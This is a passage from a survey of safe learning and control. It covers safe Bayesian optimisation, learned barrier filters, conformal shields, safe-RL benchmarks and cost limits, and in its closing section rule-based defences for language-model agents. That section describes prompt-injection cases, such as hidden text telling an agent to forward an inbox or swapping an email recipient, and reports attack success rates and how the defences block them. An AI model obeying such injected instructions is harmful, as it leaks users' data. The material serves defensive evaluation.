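LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising settings but takes it out of the safety check. After a trial at x with measured score y, a new setting x′ is safe if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to x′, so the score at x′ can't be below h. This holds with certainty if L and E are right. Users can then set β however they like, since a bad choice can only slow the search.

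LoSBO still needs L, which Fiedler and colleagues calculated from the true function in their tests, adding 10% for rounding. They gave SafeOpt the same L, so the comparison between the two is fair. But LoSBO's zero failures follow from the proof and don't show that a user could have found L.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can often get a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that estimating this limit, L, is about as hard as estimating the norm. The example they use to explain large norms also shows why slopes can be a problem. If a controller multiplies any deviation by 0.9999 at each step, the machine settles down, but at 1.0001 the deviation grows without limit. A tiny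 change in the setting therefore causes an enormous change in the score, right at the edge of the safe region. Still, it is easier for engineers to debate a slope limit with each other than to debate the norm.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from the trials. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each and discards some of the largest. It then uses the largest one left, unless a neural network's estimate is higher. As trials accumulate, the random functions differ less and the bound tightens.

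The proof requires the unknown function's norm to behave like one more random draw from the same source as the 1,000. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the source of real-world functions, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. The user must accept a recipe for typical functions instead of guessing a number for the norm. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, while the chosen settings allowed failures on about one in ten. Like the 1,000, the test functions were random sums of bumps, so the assumption was more likely to hold than it would be on a real machine.

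Other tests were less favourable to the assumption. Tokmak and colleagues trained controllers for six simulated tasks, then altered the simulators, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. Their algorithm tuned the controllers without an unsafe trial and improved the reward in all six tasks. SafeOpt often broke the safety threshold when given a small norm and mostly got stuck when given a large one. They also tuned two settings of a real pendulum's balancing controller in 30 trials, all of them safe. This was a real test because nobody knew the true norm, but it covered only one machine and two settings.

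### Learning the dynamics and the barrier

A designer can use data to learn the parts of a full safety filter, one that checks every action. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, November 2026) does this for a simulated small racing car. One neural network learned the dynamics from short bursts of random driving. A second learned to imitate an expert driver on an empty track, and a third learned the barrier function, the safety margin that must not become negative.

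The barrier network needed examples of safe and unsafe states. Vamsi and colleagues simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each state, using the learned dynamics and the limits of the steering and motor. They labelled a state safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear of the obstacle for 1.5 seconds. Checking only whether the car was touching the obstacle would have missed states in which a crash was already unavoidable. These made up 0.34% of the apparently safe states at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s.

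The experiment compared three systems on 200 track layouts not used for tuning. The first was a planner with no filter. The second added a conventional filter whose hand-written equations left out tyre slip and motor delay. The third used the same planner with the learned filter. "Unsafe" means that the car hit something or left the track.

| System | Unsafe layouts at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe layouts at 4.0 m/s |
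|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Planner with a filter based on the wrong model | 58 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Planner with the learned filter | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The filter with the wrong model was much worse than no filter, whereas the filter for the car on the wet road only failed to help. A filter overrides the planner, so if its model is wrong, it can replace a good action with a bad one.

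The learned filter's perfect record also depends partly on the simulator. Vamsi and colleagues read the rates of change for training directly from the simulated car, but on a real car they would have to estimate them from recorded positions and speeds. The random driving carried no risk in simulation, but someone would have to do it with a real car before any filter existed to protect it. They write that their method "reduces rather than removes" the safety knowledge a designer has to supply. The filter also works only up to a certain speed. At 6 m/s the front tyres lose their grip, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

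### What happened when the road became slippery

The main comparison used the same friction as the training data. Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the simulated track's friction without changing the learned parts, and ran 16 layouts at 4.0 m/s.

| Friction (training value 1.0) | Planner alone, unsafe | With learned filter, unsafe | Planner alone, reached goal | With learned filter, reached goal |
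|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

This is the right kind of test because the error is in the car, not in the filter's copy of it. The results favour the filter at both levels, but 16 layouts is a very small sample. For the lower friction, Vamsi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, so a filter with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. At the milder level, three failures against none would give a p-value of 0.25 on the paired test used for their main result. A system that fails on 17% of layouts would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 16 without a failure. The filter therefore probably tolerates some loss of grip, but this test is too small to establish its failure rate.

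The filter always keeps steering and motor commands within the car's physical limits. When it can't satisfy every constraint at once, it may relax, at a penalty, the barrier condition that keeps the car away from obstacles. In the same test, it did this on 0.16% of steps at the original friction, and on 1.4% and 1.0% at the two lower levels. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers the commands but not collision avoidance, for which the evidence is experimental.

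### When the agent is unsure where it is

Even a filter with a perfect model of the dynamics has to know the current state. An aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, for example, might use a neural network to estimate its position from camera images, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield for this situation in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*.

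The first step is to construct an ordinary shield, as if the aircraft's position were always known. The second is to change the network's output from a single position to a set of possible ones, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. This method measures the network's errors on images for which the true position is known, then makes the sets large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, say 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. If the aircraft might be at the left edge or in the centre, and turning left is unsafe at the edge, the shield blocks a left turn.

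Scarbro and colleagues report that this shield can make unsafe states less likely than one that relies on the network's single best estimate. It needs the dynamics and a collection of images with known positions, but not a model of how the camera produces images, which would be very hard to write. The collected images must also resemble those the camera will capture in use, which is difficult to ensure because the shield affects where the aircraft goes. The guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues aim for is optimistic because it assumes perfect perception after the current step.

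A cautious shield can also leave the agent with no permitted action if none is safe for every position in the set. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the system could then hand control to a human, which is reasonable for an aircraft on a taxiway but less so for one in flight.

### From one step to a whole journey

A guarantee for each step can be nearly worthless for a whole run. Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound for shields with perfect perception that block every action whose risk is above a limit λ. If the agent starts safe and never gets stuck, the probability that it stays safe for n steps is at least

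(1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.01, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.99 for a single step, but it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, over 100 steps and to about 0.00004 over 1,000. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety over 100 steps would require a λ of about 0.0001.

The bound is a worst case, and a particular agent may be far safer. But a designer who wants a guarantee, rather than a good record in tests, can count on only a 0.37 probability of avoiding harm. Making the shield look further ahead when it calculates risk doesn't improve the bound, though it may help a particular system.

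### Certifying a safety margin while the system runs

Engineers often handle an uncertain model by adding an allowance for model error to the barrier condition. The filter then permits an action only if the predicted safety margin is still large enough after subtracting this allowance. A large allowance slows the system, as a cautious braking rate slowed the car. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, October 2026) presents a method that starts with a large allowance and tests whether a smaller one would be enough.

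After each step, the method compares the predicted safety margin with the actual one. A candidate allowance fails on that step if the shortfall is larger than the allowance. Each candidate has a score that measures the evidence for it. In one example, which tests whether a candidate fails less than 10% of the time, the score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 after every step without a failure and by 0.55 after a failure. The candidate passes when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no failures. One failure cancels the gain from about 12 steps without one.

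If the candidate failed at least 10% of the time, this bet would be fair at best, and the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the system checked it. An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a significant result by chance.

However, the certificate shows only that the candidate's risk was below the limit at some point during the test, and the risk may have risen since. In an example with simulated share prices, a candidate's risk was below the limit when the candidate passed but later rose above it. Trakas and colleagues therefore use a certified allowance only while a second calculation shows that the risk can't have risen too far. This calculation requires the designer to know how quickly risk can change with the machine's state, its commands and the disturbances. The designer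 must also supply a large starting allowance that always works.

The method was tested on a simulated robot in a maze, with 200 runs for each version. The best version cut the average allowance to 52% of the starting value and the journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The estimated risk did not exceed the limit in any of the 200 runs. With two existing methods, it exceeded the limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, respectively, but those methods are designed to keep the average failure rate near the limit and provide no guarantee for each step. The second was about as fast as the new method.

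How much the robot gained depended on what the designers knew. A version with cruder bounds on how risk can change kept 97% of the starting allowance and saved no time. The method learns how large an allowance the robot needs, but both versions relied on limits, known in advance, on the size of the disturbances and on how their distribution could shift.

The per-step limit in these tests was 30%. A failure here means that the robot's safety margin shrank faster than the barrier condition allows, which usually does not involve a collision. Trakas and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe region at any point in a run. With the settings of the test above, that bound reaches 100% five steps after a smaller allowance could first pass, so it gives no useful information about the rest of the run.

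### Looking ahead in a learned model

The racing car's state can be described with six numbers, but an agent that sees only camera images has to learn its own description. It can do this with a world model, a set of neural networks that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. Other networks predict the reward and the safety cost from the latent state. Running the model forward would let a shield look ahead, as an Atari shield does with the game's emulator, but without the game's code. The shield could then block actions that lead to high predicted costs.

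Such a shield would inherit the world model's mistakes. If the latent state leaves out a patch of ice, the imagined futures won't include a skid. Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Even the racing car's learned dynamics model, which had to predict only six numbers, was typically off by 8.5 cm after one second.

PIGDreamer, which uses extra simulator information in training but not at deployment, trains its policy with this kind of look-ahead. Huang and colleagues train two world models side by side. One receives only the observations that the deployed agent will have, and the other receives the simulator's true state. A training penalty pulls the first model's latent states towards ones that also draw on the extra information, so the agent learns to infer as much as it can from its own observations. The policy trains on sequences that the models generate.

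Huang and colleagues support this design with a theorem that the estimated value of a situation is at least as high with the extra information as without it. For safety costs, this means that agents without the information underestimate risk. For rewards, they conclude that the extra information produces better policies, but the theorem doesn't show that, because their estimate averages what an agent would earn if it could see the true state. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors. An agent that can see through doors earns 1. An agent that has to guess earns 0.5 on average, and giving its critic the value of 1 doesn't help it guess.

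The case for PIGDreamer therefore rests on its experiments, which used two sets of simulated robot tasks, Safety-Gymnasium and Guard. The fairest comparison is with other methods that also receive the extra information during training, since an advantage over a method without it could come from the information alone. Huang and colleagues report that PIGDreamer outperformed such methods on performance, robustness and efficiency. Their main figure is a 136% improvement in performance with 28% more training time. They present this as evidence that PIGDreamer uses the information better, but their introduction doesn't name the baseline for either percentage. If the baseline is the same agent without the information, the 136% measures the benefit of the information, and the advantage over other methods that have it could be much smaller.

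PIGDreamer has no protection against an inaccurate simulator, because both of its world models learned their dynamics from that simulator.

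## What does a benchmark measure when the safety rule is already written?

An agent can learn from experience how its surroundings behave, but it can't learn from experience alone which outcomes people consider unsafe. PIGDreamer, for example, learned its own model of the dynamics but still needed the simulator to report every unsafe event. Most research on safe reinforcement learning relies on such a signal, called a cost function. Somebody has to write it before training starts, so a benchmark that supplies one already defines what counts as unsafe.

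### Rewards, costs and a limit

The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, dynamics and a reward, plus a cost function and a limit d, also called the threshold. At each step t the agent receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ. The aim is to find the policy with the highest

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Some versions give later steps less weight. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode may exceed it.

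Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like a price on cost. The agent maximises

reward − λ·(cost − d),

and after each round of training λ rises if the cost was above d and falls if it was below, though never to less than zero.

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 25 and a choice of two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 60, and the careful one earns 20 at a cost of 10. The term λ·d is the same for both, so the robot compares 30 − 60λ with 20 − 10λ, which are equal when λ is 0.2. Training starts with λ at zero, so the robot picks the fast policy, whose cost is 35 over the limit. If λ rises by 0.002 for each unit over the limit and falls by 0.002 for each unit under it, it reaches 0.07 after one round, 0.14 after two and 0.21 after three. The careful policy then scores 17.9 and the fast one 17.4, so the robot switches. Its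 cost is now 15 below the limit, so λ drops to 0.18 and the robot switches back.

In the long run, it drives fast in 30% of episodes. Its average reward is 23 and its average cost is exactly 25, so it meets the limit even though each fast episode has a cost of 60.

### OpenAI's argument for a separate cost

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed making this framework the standard one for safe exploration, which means avoiding harm while learning by trial and error. They compared it with the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The delivery robot would drive fast with a penalty of 0.19 per unit of cost and carefully with 0.21, but its designer couldn't know that before training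 it, whereas a designer can state a limit in advance. Ray and colleagues added that a fixed penalty doesn't address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

A designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so critics might say the framework is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Ray and colleagues replied that researchers can train cost functions on human feedback, as they already do with reward functions. They expected separate lists of dos and don'ts to be easier to learn and reuse, since a rule against hitting people, for instance, applies whatever a robot is building. This is plausible, but they offered it as a conjecture, and their experiments couldn't test it because they had written all the cost functions by hand.

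### Where the cost signal comes from

Those experiments used Safety Gym, a benchmark released with the paper. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered area. Depending on the task, it must avoid forbidden circles on the ground, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The simulator tracks where all of these are and checks at every step whether the robot has touched one. The cost for that step is 1 if it has and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit on total cost at 25, so the robot is allowed to do something unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps.

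The simulator also makes hazards easy for the robot to detect. By default, the software fills in the robot's distance readings from its list of objects instead of tracing rays through the scene, and it uses a separate sensor for each kind of object. The forbidden circles have no physical substance, so a real distance sensor would not detect them.

Later benchmarks follow the same pattern. Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. In the six tasks that Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, took from it, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit or for each collision. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, introduced a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster. Some of its costs are graded. Inside a round hazard, for example, the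 cost is proportional to

1 − (distance from the centre) / (radius),

which the simulator can calculate because it has the exact position and size of every hazard.

How privileged this knowledge is depends on the rule. A real robot can measure its own speed, so a speed limit carries over easily from the benchmark. A rule about dangerous areas also requires a detector that recognises them, and the detector will make mistakes.

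Even a perfect detector would only enforce the rule as written. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, the robot can knock over a vase at a safety cost of 0, while touching a vase in the harder version has a cost of 1. A robot that broke the vase in every episode of the easier version could still get a perfect safety score. The score measures whether the robot follows the stated rule, so it would be the same if the designer had left the vase out by mistake.

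### What CRAX found

CRAX has eight tasks, including steering around hazards, walking under a low ceiling and walking with certain feet off the ground. Each has three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 versions. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods and PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost. They trained each method with ten random seeds for 500 million steps per run. A method counted as safe if the average cost of its final policies was below 25, and it won a version if it earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

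| Method | How it handles cost | Versions won | Versions in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 8 | 17 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update while bounding the cost | 6 | 20 of 24 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when under the limit and reduces cost when over it | 3 | 14 of 24 |
| PPOLag | Uses a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 23 of 24 |
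| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 3 of 24 |
| PPOPID | Uses a multiplier with damped swings | 1 | 19 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 12 of 24 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left | 1 | 6 of 24 |

No method dominated. PPOLag was the most reliably safe but often earned little reward. An agent can score well on safety because it has hardly learned to do anything. In the hardest version of the foot-lifting task, P3O ranked first with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6.

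In these tests the agents received numerical readings of their own movements and surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the methods on camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of them learned a useful policy, and on the other three they earned less reward and had more trouble keeping to the limit. One of the four was plain PPO, which has no safety rule, so at least part of the difficulty comes from learning from images. The image-based agents still had the simulator's exact cost signal during training, which a real robot with only a camera wouldn't have.

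*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), an earlier benchmark built on the video game Doom, gives some idea of how much perfect perception helps. Its agents learn from the player's view of the game. In one task, the researchers replaced this view with an image in which the game software had coloured every object by type. The agent's reward rose by 21%, while its penalties for unsafe behaviour stayed similar.

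### When the agent never sees the rule

In the 2017 grid worlds of Leike and colleagues, by contrast, the agent never receives the rule used to score it. If researchers passed that rule on, for example through a penalty signal for pushing the box into a corner, a constrained method could learn by trial and error to take the longer route. The world would then test whether an agent follows a rule against trapping the box, rather than whether it avoids damage that nobody mentioned. Comparing this method with one that lacks the penalty signal would be as unfair as giving only one of them a hint about the laps in Boat Race.

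A low score on a hidden rule is also hard to interpret, because an agent that breaks an unstated rule might follow a stated one perfectly. The two designs have different purposes. Ray and colleagues note that Leike and colleagues intended only one of their worlds to measure safe exploration, which is the whole subject of Safety Gym.

### How the limit changes the ranking

All of CRAX's safe methods receive the same cost signal, so they compete on equal terms, but their ranking still depends on where the designers set the cost limit. In the easiest version of the Goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 but counted as unsafe because its cost was 25.1, so PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The typical uncertainty on this task is about 5%, or more than one point at a cost of 25, so the 0.2 difference in cost means very little. Allowing costs up to one point over the limit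 would change the winner in 3 of the 24 versions and raise CRPO from three wins to five, level with FOCOPS.

A loose limit can also leave nothing to test. Plain PPO, which has no safety method, won the easiest version of the low-ceiling task because its cost was only 20.2. To avoid this, designers often base limits on how agents perform. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues set the default limits by experiment so that the tasks would be hard but leave some room for error. Li and colleagues gave harder tasks higher limits, with 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. When they applied a limit of 20 to all three, the reward of an agent that knew the true cost function fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button.

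Li and colleagues argue that uniform limits make some tasks trivial and others nearly impossible, so the scores no longer separate good methods from bad ones. This is a good reason to adjust the limits when comparing algorithms. But adjusting them doesn't make the resulting policies safe in practice, since a factory wouldn't accept twice as many collisions just because a robot's job was harder. A limit meant to ensure safety has to come from how much harm people will tolerate, which is another piece of knowledge that the benchmark supplies.

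### The weight on cost and other settings

The PPOCost baseline has a different problem, which is that it subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight without using the cost limit. In the easiest version of one HASARD task, collecting weapons without exceeding a carrying capacity, its cost was 3.67, while the safe methods' costs ranged from 32.87 to 52.41. PPOCost was far more cautious than necessary, and its reward was 5.47, compared with 8.99 for PPOPID. In another task, shooting targets without hitting bystanders, its cost was 24.04, while the safe methods' costs were between 5.03 and 7.09.

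These results support Ray and colleagues' point that nobody can tell in advance which penalty is right. They also make PPOCost a weak baseline. A Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier during training until the cost is near the limit, which amounts to searching for the right weight. A fairer comparison would try several weights for PPOCost too, and count the extra training needed. HASARD examines other weights, but its main comparison includes only one version of PPOCost. CRAX varies the safety settings of five methods, but not PPOCost's weight.

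Settings that have nothing to do with safety can matter more than how a method handles cost. FOCOPS won all three versions of CRAX's Push task. PPOLag, like the other PPO-based methods, has a setting that limits how far one update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the easiest version, PPOLag's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, with its cost still just under 25. FOCOPS earned 50.3 in the same tests. Its win in that version may therefore owe more to PPOLag's default settings than to how either method handles cost.

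### Violations during training

CRAX's main results cover only the final policies. That is reasonable if all training happens in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. But Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, because people and other complex parts of an environment are hard to simulate. So they recommended also reporting the average cost per step over all of training.

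Tomilin and colleagues report a similar measure for four methods in an appendix to CRAX: how far an agent's cost exceeded the limit, averaged over training. P3O, which won the most versions, had the largest average overshoot on seven of the eight tasks. When the task was to walk below a speed limit, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. Someone training a real robot might therefore prefer a method that won fewer versions but overshot less during training.

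An average can also hide how violations were spread out. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, the method WCSAC had a lower average cost per training step than SAC-Lag (0.18 compared with 0.33). But in the worst tenth of episodes from the middle third of training, WCSAC's longest unsafe runs averaged 56% of the episode, compared with 26% for SAC-Lag. These figures come from three seeds per method. The measure is less reliable for comparing all five methods in the study, because it takes the worst episode in each batch, and on this task two methods collected 20 episodes per batch while the others collected one.

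Whether many short violations are worse than a few long ones depends on the danger. Briefly touching a hot surface may be harmless, but even a brief collision with a person may do harm. An ordinary cost function adds up the unsafe steps, so it treats the two patterns alike unless its designer accounts for the difference.

### How much is a written rule worth?

One way to find out is to take the rule away and make the agent learn it. Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, learns a cost function from comparisons. It receives pairs of recorded episodes with a label saying which is safer, and a second label saying whether each one is safe at all. It then looks for a cost function C under which

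P(episode 1 is safer than episode 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

fits the labels. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to learn rewards from human preferences.

Comparisons show which episodes are worse but not by how much. Suppose nine episodes each have a true cost of 10 and a tenth costs 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 25. A learned cost function might correctly rank the tenth episode as the worst but give it a cost of only 60. The average would then be 15, and the agent would appear safe. PbCRL counters this by pushing the learned cost of unsafe episodes well above the limit.

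Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method that received the true cost function, and with PPO-BT, which learns from comparisons without the correction. They ran each method with five seeds.

| Task | Limit | Reward, true rule | Reward, PbCRL | Cost, true rule | Cost, PbCRL | Cost, PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,367 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 5.58 |
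| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 2,659 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 5,247 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.89 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.41 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 3.20 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 8.73 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 |

PbCRL's average cost was below the limit on all six tasks. Having to learn the rule barely reduced its reward on Goal, but reduced it by about 10% on the three running tasks and by a third on Push. Without the correction, PPO-BT learned a rule that was too lenient and went over the limit on five tasks. A third method, RLSF, learned a rule that was much too strict, and its reward on Goal was only 5.78.

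The gap, and therefore the value of a written rule, also depends on the limit, even within one benchmark. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 for every task, PbCRL's shortfall fell from 33% to 2% on Push and rose from 3% to 32% on Button.

These figures probably understate what a written rule is worth, because the written rule also produced the labels. In the robot tasks, a program compared the episodes instead of a person. It calculated each episode's true cost and answered up to 20,000 queries without error. The recordings for the first 18,000 queries came from a PPO-Lag agent, which itself needs a cost function to train. Li and colleagues describe simulated labels as standard practice, since asking people at this scale would be very expensive, and they list assuming error-free feedback as a limitation. When they corrupted 10% of the labels on Goal, the distance between the learned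 and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 to 36.8. With 30% corrupted, it reached 82.8, slightly worse than the uncorrected method. They didn't report how the resulting policies behaved.

The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recover a rule that somebody has already written, if it gets enough accurate answers about it. People's judgements of what is unsafe may be less consistent than a formula, and may not fit a sum of costs.

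In one preliminary test, Li and colleagues used human judgements to train a small language model to be helpful and harmless. Another AI model judged the answers, and PbCRL's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for an existing method based on the same kind of comparisons. This test has no baseline with access to the true rule, because nobody has written a formula for harmlessness.

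## Can rules and world models be written for language-model agents?

There are no equations of motion for an assistant that reads email, edits files and runs code. Nobody can list what a colleague's next message might contain, and no simulator flags a violation when the assistant sends a file to the wrong person. Developers therefore usually limit their rules to the agent's tool calls. A tool is a function, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file, that the surrounding software runs when the language model calls it. Each call has a name and arguments, such as a recipient and an attachment, so an ordinary program can inspect the call before the software runs it.

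Most of these rules aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For instance, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox, and the agent might follow it. The usual benchmark, AgentDojo (2024), combines 97 harmless tasks in office work, team chat, banking and travel with 35 attacker goals to make 949 test cases. Researchers report both how many attacks succeed and how many harmless tasks the agent completes, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

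### One rule, from request to blocked email

Suppose an employee tells an assistant to find Anna's address in the meeting notes and send her the budget file. An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Anna's address with another one. The company has a rule that the budget file may go only to people who already have permission to read it. The rule takes effect in four steps:

1. The language model asks for the email tool, with the address from the notes as the recipient and the budget file as the attachment.
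2. The software holds the call and looks up the rules for the email tool.
3. It compares the recipient with the list of people who may read the file.
4. The address isn't on the list, so the software blocks the call and returns an error, or asks the employee to decide.

The check is an ordinary program, so nothing written in the notes can override it. Unlike a shield, it doesn't predict what will happen after the action, so it needs no model of the dynamics. However, its list must be correct. If Anna joined last week and isn't on it, the software blocks a legitimate email. If the list still includes someone who has left the company, the file can leak to them.

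Developers can write such a rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Here the trigger is an attempt to send an email, the check is whether the recipient lacks permission, and the response is to ask the employee. With *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), developers instead list what the agent may do. A rule might allow the email tool only if the recipient is a particular address, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

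CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also tracks where each piece of information came from. It uses two language models. The first sees only the employee's request and writes a short program to read the notes, extract Anna's address and send the file. The second reads the notes and returns the address, but has no tools. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox, because the program is already written. It can still change the address, so CaMeL needs a rule as well. As the program runs, CaMeL labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a short Python function checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

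Much of CaMeL's protection comes from these rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without them. Without the rules, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent ran on the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

### Who wrote the rules, and what had they seen?

CaMeL's developers wrote its rules for AgentDojo's tools, and the two papers have the same first author, Edoardo Debenedetti, so the developers knew the benchmark's tasks and attacks. They may not have fitted the rules to these. For example, one rule requires a new password to come from the user, which would suit any bank. But results on AgentDojo can't show how well the rules would work for tools the developers had never seen. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of a comparison on a different benchmark, partly because its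 rules are benchmark-specific.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) count 28 of these rules. They reran CaMeL on the 97 harmless tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The table compares their result with tests of Progent and AgentSpec.

| System and test | Who wrote the rules | What the rule-writer could see | Harm that got through | Harmless tasks completed |
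|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Its developers | All tasks and attacks | None in the reruns with rules on | 49 of 97 |
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o, apart from a general permission to use harmless read-only tools | The user's request and the tools, then what the tools returned | 1.0% of attacks (39.9% without Progent) | About as many as without Progent |
| AgentSpec, household robot | Its developers | The benchmark's descriptions of each risk | None in ten hazard categories | 54.26% (58.62% without AgentSpec) |

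CaMeL's figure of 49 tasks reflects the model's limitations as well as the effect of the rules. In 22 cases, the rules permitted the model's program, but it didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. The rules rejected at least 17 harmless tasks, or 18% of the total, with no attacker present. CaMeL also failed 9 tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues' system completed, mostly because of rules about facts such as who may read a file.

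Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without rules, explaining that choosing them would mean making "arbitrary choices among many possibilities" and that the results would depend on the choice. They tested only the separation between the two models, on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones. Averaged over five models, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0% even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't measure whether a defence helps that model. The 0% rate doesn't make the model immune to injected instructions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models sometimes obeyed an injected instruction, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

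Separating the two models reduces task completion even without rules. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5. CaMeL also needed the format of each tool's output in advance, because its first model writes the whole program before any tool has run. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to every tool description, as CaMeL's developers had done. They call this a modest, one-time job, which is probably right for a company's own tools. It would be harder for tools that the company doesn't control, since their output can change without notice.

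Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules from the descriptions of risks in the benchmarks they used. For the household robot, 12 rules covered 250 dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, blocked 96 of them. This shows that a short list of rules can cover many variations of a known hazard, but the rule-writers had read about every hazard in the test. In a driving test, AgentSpec prevented every violation in eight scenarios, but the rules and the scenarios came from the same earlier project.

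AgentSpec's test on computer code shows how much scoring depends on judgement. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent had not written the risky code it was asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Wang and colleagues, acting as the user, then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

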